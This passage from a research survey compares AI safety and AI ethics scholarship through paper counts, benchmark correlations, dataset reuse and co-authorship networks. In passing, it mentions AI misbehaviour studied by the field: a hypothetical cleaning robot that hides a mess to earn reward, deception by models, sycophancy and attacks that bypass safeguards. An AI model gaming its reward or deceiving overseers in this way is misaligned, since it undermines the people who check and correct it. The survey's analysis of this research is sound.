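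The researcher who judged the models' disagreements sided with the second model in 18 of 30 first-stage cases about whether to keep a paper. In all 18, the first model had kept a paper that did not belong. A later, stricter stage removed many such papers. The researcher saw only cases where the models disagreed, so mistakes that both models made went unnoticed. These problems cast little doubt on the overall trend, because safety's share grew roughly thirteenfold and the counts before and after the stricter stage rose in parallel.

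*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on LessWrong, gives very similar figures. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Safety's share was 0.3% in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025, and it was 8.3% at the two conferences with results for 2026. This is weak confirmation of Silva and Oduro's results, because the post used nearly the same four classes and a model from the same family. The 2026 figure does suggest that the growth continued.

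### What the safety papers study

Three topics account for 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend (398). Few papers address catastrophe directly, even though the definition of safety came from frameworks about catastrophic risk. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by models, or ways to control a model that might be working against its developers.

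These results don't show that safety researchers care little about catastrophe, because the labels record only a paper's topic and not the reason for studying it. One researcher may work on interpretability in the hope of detecting deceptive models, while another may simply find neural networks interesting. Silva and Oduro also left out preprints, workshops and company reports, which include a lot of work on dangerous capabilities. Counts of the smaller topics also differ between sources. The LessWrong post lists 55 papers on dangerous capabilities at three conferences, while Silva and Oduro found 11 at ten. The post covers slightly different years, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

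Safety researchers also use a narrow range of evidence. Ninety-four percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers include a study of people and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, compared with 10.5% and 4.8% of ethics papers. The definitions probably explain less of this contrast, since they don't cover methods. But counting interpretability as safety raises the share of safety papers that analyse the inside of a model, which is 38%, compared with 2% of ethics papers.

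### Harm to people

According to Silva and Oduro, 11% of safety abstracts have at least one sentence that mentions a harm AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The safety figure hardly changed as the field grew.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions. Each paper has only one label, and Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. The classifier will therefore tend to put a paper under ethics if its abstract dwells on such a harm, whoever wrote it. The 22% of ethics abstracts that don't mention harm may come from technical papers, on privacy for example, whose authors take the harm for granted.

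The safety figure also depends on what counts as mentioning harm to people. The language model was instructed to ignore catastrophic risk on its own and vague references to "harmful content", so an abstract that warned of human extinction and named no other harm would not count. A looser rule would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot, but not above about 63%, because 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind.

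Silva and Oduro class papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem. If we counted all 690 ethics papers on social bias and stereotypes as safety papers instead, and assumed that every one of them mentioned harm to people, 33% of safety papers and 73% of ethics papers would mention it. Even this generous change would leave a large gap, and at least some of it seems to come from real differences in what researchers write about. Only 2% of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people, compared with 17% for alignment training and 22% for red-teaming.

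Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety ignores harm to Black people, but they acknowledge that this result comes partly from their rule about social bias. The count of eight also depends on which papers the classifier labeled as safety, although they present it as independent of the class labels.

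The study's other evidence is more persuasive. Of the 254 papers in either class that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all papers in the study. Some examined safety measures, including toxicity filters and alignment training that harm speakers of African American English. Safety researchers could reasonably consider such failures part of their own field, but these papers described them as bias.

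### How other definitions change the answer

Researchers agree much more about what AI ethics is than about what AI safety is. Before Silva and Oduro's study, Roytburg and Miller sorted papers from many of the same conferences, using a definition of safety that included robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro's first-stage classifier matched 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. It put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning.

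In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers at leading machine learning and language conferences. Their definition of AI safety includes discrimination, which is one of its main topics, as well as hate speech and false information. Silva and Oduro would class much of this as ethics or reliability. Safety defined this way was already a sizeable subject in 2022, at about 9% of papers, and rose to about 12% in 2025.

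| Source | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Largest topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Mainly peer-reviewed papers in two databases, up to November 2023 | Any AI research motivated by a need for safe systems | Noise and outliers |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Interpretability |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Machine learning and language conferences, 2022–2025 | Keywords for a wide range of harms, including discrimination | False information; discrimination and hate speech |

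*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, gives the broadest count. It estimates that about 45,000 articles on topics commonly linked to AI safety or security appeared between 2018 and 2023. ETO found them with a model it trained for the purpose, and warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. Growth also looks slower on this broader definition. According to ETO's data page *AI safety*, the yearly number of articles with an American author rose by 66% from 2019 to 2024, and the number with a Chinese author by 365%. Over the same period, the LessWrong post shows an increase from 9 papers to 370.

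The latest counts by topic in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) are also based on keywords. They cover papers on what the report calls responsible AI at six conferences, including FAccT and AIES. The report counted 1,521 such papers in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024. A paper can appear under more than one topic.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 |
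| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 |

Security and safety is now the largest topic in Stanford HAI's count, as Silva and Oduro's results would suggest. But the number of fairness papers more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, almost keeping pace with safety. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety papers increased eightfold over those two years. The two counts use different categories. Stanford HAI's "security" includes cyber threats that have little to do with misalignment, and its transparency category probably includes some interpretability papers. Its keyword search also identified only 67% of FAccT papers and 55% of AIES papers as responsible AI in 2025, although both conferences are devoted to the subject. A search built around these four topics could easily miss papers on labour or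 the environment.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Because research takes time and conferences usually publish papers several months after submission, a response to ChatGPT should appear partly in 2023 and more fully in 2024. The narrow counts fit this timing well, with safety's share of papers rising only slightly in 2023 and then more than doubling in 2024.

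The mix of topics also changed. In 2020, 19 of Silva and Oduro's 34 safety papers were about understanding models, and another six were about agent foundations, the abstract theory of how a rational machine would behave. By 2025, 60% of safety papers were about attacking or constraining models, while agent foundations had fallen below 1%. Work on red-teaming and safeguards became much more common once there were chatbots to attack and protect.

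Nearly every explanation predicts more safety papers after 2022, so we can't tell from the timing which feature of this period mattered. Chatbots exposed a huge number of users to new risks, which gave researchers who choose topics by the size of the harm a reason to switch. Chatbots are also easy to experiment on, which made some safety questions more tractable. AI companies had new products to protect, and philanthropic and government funding changed over the same years. In 2023, prominent figures in the industry publicly warned about human extinction. These changes reached the whole field at roughly the same time, so there is no unaffected group of researchers to use as a comparison.

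Some of the increase may come from a change in vocabulary. Once "safety" and "alignment" became popular words, researchers might have used them in abstracts that would earlier have mentioned only robustness. A language model that classifies papers by their titles and abstracts could then count more safety papers even though the research had hardly changed.

The size of the shift also depends on what safety research is compared with. Safety research, broadly defined, grew more slowly than research on generative AI, the technology that supposedly prompted it. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to just over 2,000 in 2025, while papers on generative AI rose from about 900 to 9,000. For every nine papers on generative AI, there were therefore about six safety papers in 2022 and two in 2025. These ratios are rough because some of the safety papers were about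 other kinds of AI.

Fairness could serve as a comparison, since ChatGPT was less obviously relevant to research on bail or credit decisions than to work on misuse. If its release mainly drew attention to misalignment and misuse, we would expect safety research to grow faster than fairness research. Silva and Oduro's figures show this pattern, with fairness staying near 40% of ethics papers while safety rose sharply above it. In Stanford HAI's figures, both topics nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, which would suggest a general rise in concern about AI. This comparison cannot settle which explanation is right until researchers agree on a definition.

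*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to search the affiliations and acknowledgments of safety papers for a list of safety organisations, AI companies, training programmes and funders. The search found a link to the list in five of nine papers in 2019, but in only 150 of 954 in 2026. The post estimates that the search missed about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to change this result. Most of the growth thus came from people outside the established safety community, and that community's usual funders probably didn't pay for most of it directly. They could still have contributed indirectly by making safety a respectable topic for people they never funded.

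## Datasets, metrics and the choice of measurable problems

Most of the recent growth in safety research came from people with no visible link to the field's usual funders, so something besides grants probably drew them in. One possible reason is that the problems are tractable. There is good evidence that researchers prefer easy measurements once they have picked a harm, but it is harder to show that this preference also determines which harms they pick.

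### One lender, two questions

Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan, and a researcher wants to know whether the software treats two groups of applicants equally. The figures in this table are made up.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Would repay | Would repay and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 140 | 112 |
| B | 100 | 42 | 50 | 35 |

The simplest measure of fairness, demographic parity, compares approval rates:

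gap = 120/200 − 42/100 = 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18

Group A's approval rate is 18 percentage points higher than group B's. Another researcher may object that the groups differ in their ability to repay, and compare only the people who would repay. The bank approves 112 of 140 such people in group A (80%) and 35 of 50 in group B (70%), a gap of 10 points.

If the bank approves 18 more people from group B, including all 15 rejected applicants who would have repaid, both groups have an approval rate of 60% and the parity gap is zero. But the bank now approves every reliable borrower in group B and only 80% of those in group A, so the other gap has become 20 points in group B's favour. One researcher can write a paper on this conflict, another can propose an algorithm that balances the two measures, and a third can test the algorithm on new data, all without speaking to the bank or its customers.

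A researcher could also ask what the bank's lending has done to the neighbourhood where most of group B lives. That study would need:

- an outcome, such as home ownership, new businesses or evictions, preferably one that residents agree is important
- loan records with addresses from before and after the bank adopted the software, which the bank may refuse to share
- data on other lenders, since a rejected applicant may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate
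- similar neighbourhoods where the bank doesn't lend, to rule out other causes such as a factory closing
- interviews with borrowers, with rejected applicants, and with people who never applied because they expected a rejection
- several years for the effects to appear

The result would apply to one bank in one city and would not give other researchers a score to improve on. By the earlier estimates, a study with human participants can also cost 300 times as much as a computational paper. Papers on the parity gap would therefore accumulate even if every researcher thought the neighbourhood mattered more.

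*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and co-authors, describes five "traps" to show what gets lost in such simplifications. Andrus and colleagues apply the argument to AI safety as well as fairness. The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that matters, such as a loan officer who can overrule the software. The portability trap is reusing a solution where it doesn't fit. Andrus and colleagues give the example of treating loans like pretrial detention, although banks and courts work very differently. The formalism trap is expecting a formula to capture all of fairness, when people often judge a decision by its procedure, for instance by whether they could appeal. The ripple effect trap is ignoring how people change their behaviour in response to the technology, and the solutionism trap is assuming that the problem has a technical solution at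 all.

Our loan table has no column for any of this. The parity gap can still be correct, and a regulator may well want to know it, but if most papers in a field measure only such gaps, the field misses what the table leaves out.

### Why fairness researchers reuse the same data

The three datasets that dominate at FAccT also dominate fairness research elsewhere. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from seven conferences and many workshops, published between 2014 and June 2021, and found 226 datasets. Adult Income appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, while more than 100 appeared only once.

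All three datasets have serious flaws. Adult Income comes from a 1994 survey. Its task, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, has little practical use, and the results change a lot if that threshold moves. COMPAS records whether people were arrested again, not whether they committed another crime. If the police arrest one group more readily, an unfair algorithm trained and tested on these records can look fair.

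German Credit, the most revealing case, describes loans from 1973 to 1975, and its original documentation contained mistakes. One code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so the data cannot show each applicant's sex. A corrected description appeared in 2019, but researchers went on publishing results about sex discrimination based on the faulty one. People mainly interested in lending discrimination would probably have noticed the problem. Many researchers seem to have just needed a standard table for testing an algorithm.

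Fabris and colleagues suggest that the datasets became popular because influential early works used them. Researchers with a new method then had a reason to test it on the same data as existing methods. Using a familiar dataset also reassures reviewers that the authors know the field's conventions and didn't invent data to suit their algorithm. Tractability and disciplinary norms reinforce each other because the data that are easiest to use are also the data that reviewers expect.

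The survey documents more than 200 alternatives, so a shortage can't be the whole explanation. But some are not public, and researchers may not know about others. One team presented its collection of faces with race labels as only the second of its kind when at least four were already available.

The survey cannot show that free data attracted researchers to fairness, because Fabris and colleagues searched titles for words such as "fair", "bias" and "equal" and so found only articles already about fairness. Concern about a harm can also lead researchers to adopt a dataset. ProPublica compiled the COMPAS data for a news investigation, and the dataset became a benchmark because people were already worried about the software.

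### Motives and measurements

A better test is to compare the harm researchers say they are worried about with the harm they measure. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. They distinguished allocational harms, in which a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it stereotypes, demeans or fails to recognise a group.

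Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Fifty papers gave stereotyping as a motive, and 58 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Word embeddings were the most common subject, with 54 papers. Authors often justified this work by its possible effect on software that screens job applicants, without measuring any such effect.

Finding stereotypes in a word embedding takes less effort than finding unfair hiring. A researcher can download the embedding and check whether names common among African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than names common among white Americans do. To find unfair hiring, the researcher needs an employer's software, real applications and some idea of who should have got the job.

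The gap between concern and measurement within the same papers is some of the best evidence for tractability. A funder's interest in hiring discrimination could explain why a paper opens with that subject, but not why it then measures something else. But researchers may have mentioned hiring mainly to make a technical paper sound important; Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent ethical motive in about a third of the papers. Hiring data are also hard to get partly because employers and software companies control them, so what looks like low tractability may be the result of a company's decision not to share data.

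### What successful machine learning papers value

Many researchers in both fields trained in machine learning, where a paper rarely needs to mention society. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) analysed the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and labelled more than 3,500 sentences.

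"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work. It added a new value whenever a sentence in the papers it analysed presented some other quality as desirable, and ended up with 59 values. Of these papers, 96% treated performance as a merit. Between 84% and 89% did the same for each of efficiency, quantitative evidence, continuity with earlier research and results that generalise, and 77% did so for novelty. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

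Of the 100 papers, 68 did not mention any social need, and another 17 mentioned one without explaining how the work would help. Only four made a rigorous case that their work would meet a need. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it in passing and one discussed it. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a paper expressed, but they agreed well about social need and possible harm, the more important results here.

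These papers are exceptionally successful, so they are better evidence of what the field rewards than of what its typical member believes. The newest are from 2019, a year before NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement on broader impact, and most of the authors were not trying to study harm. The study is still relevant because it describes the standards that computer scientists bring to studying a harm. A problem that has a benchmark lets them demonstrate performance, quantitative evidence and progress over past work all at once, while the neighbourhood study offers little chance to do so. The preference for benchmarks reflects disciplinary norms as much as cost, and a sociologist with the same budget might find the neighbourhood study easier to publish.

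### Making AI safety testable

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, deliberately moved AI safety research towards experiments. Earlier work had relied heavily on thought experiments about superintelligent machines. The paper instead described accidents that could happen with ordinary machine learning, using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover up a mess to get credit for a clean room. The paper's five problems were side effects, earning reward without doing the intended task, supervision when human feedback is limited, dangerous exploration, and situations that differ from the training data.

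"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed experiments. To study side effects, it suggested a simple simulated world in which an agent has to move a block without breaking obstacles such as vases, even though it isn't explicitly told to leave them intact. A graduate student could build that in a few weeks. The paper therefore gave newcomers problems they could start on immediately, but it left open whether the solutions would work for much more capable systems. It listed fairness, privacy and misuse as separate concerns.

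Benchmarks later took over much of this role, and a benchmark can be easy to use without measuring what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

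| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
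| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked general ability. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them more strongly than that adds little new information. A company could improve its scores on such benchmarks just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, hence the title. Most of the bias benchmarks did not closely track general ability.

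Ren and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks affect what researchers work on and what funders support. They also suspect that some researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to please grantmakers, but they give no data on how often this happens. They count research as safety research only if it improves something that general progress would not improve anyway. This rule is sensible for deciding where an extra researcher is most useful, but it excludes some improvements that make models safer. For example, a model that gives fewer wrong medical answers is safer for patients, even if the improvement came from scale.

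Newer studies find weaker correlations, though they use different measures. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that such figures can depend heavily on which models are sampled. The correlation between capability and the paper's misalignment measure was −0.45 for the first 21 models, 0.07 for 19 models added later, and −0.16 for all 40. The average correlation among models from the same organisation was also close to zero. *Safetywashing* used only 26 models, many of them related, so the extreme values in the table are much more trustworthy than those near the middle.

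Safety measures that are easy to automate also become less useful over time. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers generally measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions, though recent work also considers whether the answer is helpful. Another program can easily recognise a refusal, which helps explain why 94% of safety papers can rely on automated metrics. But in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of 22 models refused every request in one older test, so it couldn't rank those 11 against each other. A refusal rate also doesn't measure whether anyone would have been harmed.

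### Working where the light is

In the blog post *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) directly accuses safety researchers of choosing easy problems. He compares the field to the drunk man in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice tries to work out how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its outputs can't be trusted. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He soon has small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, the field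 fills up with people like Bob, although nobody decided that his problem was more important. Wentworth admits that under this model the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on.

Wentworth also argues that newcomers who glimpse the hardest part of a problem see no way to make progress on it, so they turn to something easier. Wentworth attributes this to effective altruist student groups recruiting people without enough technical background, and proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

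The post offers no systematic evidence for any of this. It assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place and links to earlier posts for the argument. Wentworth's model would predict the declining share of agent foundations in Silva and Oduro's counts, but the share would also fall if thousands of machine learning researchers joined a small field and brought their own methods.

Later reviews of the post on the same site were divided. One reviewer found the account of selection and of turning away from hard problems insightful, but thought that people could also do great work by following their curiosity. Another called much of the supposed streetlighting "correct prioritization by tractability" and said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in a major training programme. The disagreement is hard to resolve because theorists have different lists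 of the hard parts of alignment, and someone who avoids the easy problems could still spend ten years on the wrong hard one without helping.

### The case for tractable problems

Scientists in every field favour problems they have some chance of solving. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". Geneticists worked out the basic rules of heredity from peas and fruit flies, which breed quickly and have traits that are easy to count. What they learned later made it possible to study human disease, so they were not neglecting it. In AI, similarly, the people who kept improving the scores of early neural language models turned out to be making real progress, although many linguists had dismissed the models as shallow pattern matching.

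Measurement also lets researchers discover their mistakes. They can learn in an afternoon that a proposed safeguard fails, whereas a theory of how a superintelligent machine would behave can go untested for decades. The flaws described in this section came to light because the datasets and benchmarks were public and other researchers could check them.

Measured results have also changed products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini in 2019 found that all three companies had released new versions with much lower error rates for darker-skinned women. The companies could have ignored an essay on the politics of face recognition more easily.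 Buolamwini and Gebru had to build their own set of photographs to measure this neglected problem, and their work made it tractable for later researchers.

Regulators use such numbers too. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the loan example, this ratio would be 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. American hiring guidelines have treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign since 1978. Group fairness metrics are popular partly because they resemble this test, which lawyers already used.

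Still, solving an easy problem does not always help with the hard one. The heart drugs described earlier passed the quick test but killed patients. Someone therefore has to check from time to time that the easy problem's solution carries over. For fairness metrics, that means finding out whether people are better off after a company closes a gap, and for safety benchmarks, it means comparing scores with what models do in real use.

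### Separating tractability from funders' preferences

Wentworth's story already includes funders, who keep paying Bob because he has something to show. Funders who want evidence of progress will favour measurable problems, and researchers who need grants will learn to propose them, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The most useful cases are those in which the available data change but funding doesn't, such as when a new dataset on a neglected harm is released or researchers lose access to existing data. Twitter, by far the most common source of social media datasets in Fabris and colleagues' survey, ended free access to its data in 2023. If researchers who studied abuse on Twitter kept their grants but moved to other harms, funding could not explain the move.

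Grants for harms that are expensive to measure could also help show whether funding or tractability has more influence on what researchers study. Suppose a foundation pays ten groups to study how lending software affects neighbourhoods. If most of them do the fieldwork, money can overcome the difficulty of measurement. If most publish on parity gaps instead, tractability is the stronger influence. Funders sometimes pay for datasets, however, which changes what is tractable, and in those cases both explanations are partly right.

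Such comparisons need records that link the content of papers to their funding. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) describes a way to label values in large numbers of abstracts and lists how those values relate to funding sources as a question for later work.

Tractability does not easily explain why papers on the environment were among the rarest in Silva and Oduro's count, since anyone who trains a model can record how much electricity it uses. Perhaps researchers can easily measure only the models they run themselves, while the largest energy users are commercial systems whose owners keep the figures private. If so, there should be far more papers on the energy use of downloadable models than on that of closed ones.

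## How the two communities work apart: networks, fieldwork and surveys

Researchers learn what counts as a good problem mostly from supervisors, co-authors and reviewers. If people in AI ethics and AI safety rarely work together, each group can keep its own standards, which might help explain why they study different harms. The evidence shows that the two groups are separate, although less so than the headline figures suggest, and that they differ more in how they study harms than in which harms they consider serious.

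### Who writes papers with whom

To measure how often the two fields collaborate, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published from 2020 to 2025. Nine of the conferences cover AI, machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

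A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches, divided by the number it matches from both lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword, for example, scores 3/4. A score of 1 makes a paper "pure" safety, 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything in between makes it mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Each author also has a score, calculated the same way from all their papers.

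The main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that stay within one community. Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cara study safety, Dev and Eli study ethics, and five pairs have written papers together:

- Ada and Ben
- Ada and Cara
- Ben and Cara
- Dev and Eli
- Cara and Dev

Cara and Dev are the only pair from different fields, so homophily is 4/5, or 80%. The figures for each field are lower because both fields' totals include this pair. Four pairs include a safety researcher, and in three of them both people work on safety (75%). Two pairs include an ethics researcher, and in one of them both people work on ethics (50%).

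Some of this would happen by chance. Suppose we keep the five collaborations but assign the three safety labels and two ethics labels at random. The five people can form ten pairs, and four of those have matching labels, so we would expect homophily of 40%. Roytburg and Miller also randomly reassigned the labels in the real network 1,000 times. In a second test, they kept each author's number of collaborations but randomized who worked with whom.

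Homophily in the real network was 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and both tests showed that values this high would very rarely occur by chance. Random labels should give about 50%, because safety researchers fill roughly 55% of the places in these collaborations and ethics researchers 45% (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.5).

Roytburg and Miller go too far in taking the result to mean that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively in one field. Their network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of those authors had mixed scores. The three percentages are consistent with each other only if every author counted belongs to one of two groups. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have shared a paper, because its keywords would have given at least one of them a mixed score, so some authors in these groups must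 have mixed records. The figure is better read as showing that people tend to write with others who lean the same way.

Co-authors also resemble each other partly because of how the labels work. If Ada and Ben write a paper on red-teaming, it moves both their scores towards safety. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity, so the comparison with chance exaggerates the separation. Errors in the keywords probably make the separation look smaller. The safety list includes "explainability" and "testing", so a paper on explaining loan decisions to applicants could count as partly about safety. In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the ethics keywords matched 56% of the papers they should have excluded. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the pure and mixed labels still depend on the keywords.

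A second network, which links papers that share an author, looks less divided. Its overall homophily was 71.2%, and more than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers. Prolific authors may account for much of this, because an author with 20 papers creates 190 links.

In the five-person example, every path from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher runs through Cara and Dev, and if Cara left, the two fields would have no connection. Roytburg and Miller found a similar dependence on a few people, with the best-connected 5% of authors on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 86.4% when the field labels were shuffled. A few prolific people connect the whole network, so nearly all of this concentration would exist however the authors were divided.

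AI ethics also seems loosely connected within the co-authorship network. Among pairs of safety researchers, 23.6% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 16.9% of pairs from different fields and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be that close to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics. If norms spread through collaboration, they should spread more easily in AI safety than in AI ethics.

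Ethics and safety researchers publish at some of the same technical conferences, but safety researchers rarely publish at ethics conferences. According to Silva and Oduro, 97.1% of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language processing conferences, while the three ethics conferences in their study published only 63 safety papers in six years. A safety researcher can therefore come across ethics papers at NeurIPS but will rarely have to persuade reviewers at an ethics conference.

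It is hard to say whether 83.1% is unusually high, because researchers in different subjects generally have different co-authors, and the study includes no comparison with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing.

### What the fields share and whether they discuss it

Co-authorship doesn't show whether researchers read or answer each other's work. For the comparison of 3,555 papers described earlier, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recorded which risks the papers covered. One of them read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three types of risk. Some risks appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, such as people being unable to challenge an automated decision and companies collecting data without consent. Others appeared almost entirely in safety papers, such as agents tampering with their own reward signal, systems improving themselves, and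 AI agents colluding with one another.

The fields also had several concerns in common, but usually asked different questions about them.

| Shared concern | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Can the person affected understand and act on an explanation? | Can developers understand, monitor and control the model? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Is the system technically reliable throughout its life? |
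| Models that anyone can download | Who is accountable for them? | How could someone misuse them? |
| Undocumented training data | Does the data include copyrighted or abusive material? | What does the model memorise, and how well does it generalise? |
| Data that change over time | Does the system stay fair? | Does the system keep working? |

So two researchers can agree that a problem matters and still write papers of little use to each other. The two communities also use different methods. Almost none of the safety papers involve affected people in the design of a system, and almost none of the ethics papers trace the internal circuits of a neural network.

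Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score the full texts on two scales from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, and "integration" measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high and lower scores as low, so the two scales combine to give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
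|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

95.4% of papers fell under disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. Their scores show that most researchers work without drawing on the other field, but cannot show whether they deliberately avoid it. About seven in ten of these papers never mention the other field, and the rest mention it only in passing. Someone writing about training a model on private medical records has no particular reason to discuss human extinction.

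The counts for the rarer modes are rough. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the language model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to challenge the other field. Some ethics papers argue, for instance, that worries about losing control of AI assume it works far better than many deployed systems do. Safety papers mentioned the other field more often, but usually without discussing its positions.

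The two fields engage each other most directly over whose values an AI system should follow. About a third of the confrontation papers and a similar share of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the confrontation or bridging papers dealt with resistance to attacks on models, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Much of the work in both fields is technical, and routine technical work apparently doesn't require researchers to take a position on the other field.

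### How the safety community forms its priorities

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), examines how people in AI safety come to share a set of concerns. The researchers describe the field as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how its members develop these through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

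These activities can set priorities without anyone giving orders. A student who first reads about AI on forums that debate humanity's future will learn about extinction before unfair decisions about benefits. Career advisers can then suggest jobs that fit this concern. Forecasters attach dates and probabilities to events that have never happened, which makes it easier to compare those events with present harms and to argue for spending money on them. Training programmes introduce newcomers to established researchers. According to Transformer, researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual world, free of academia's burdens but perhaps also without some of its strengths.

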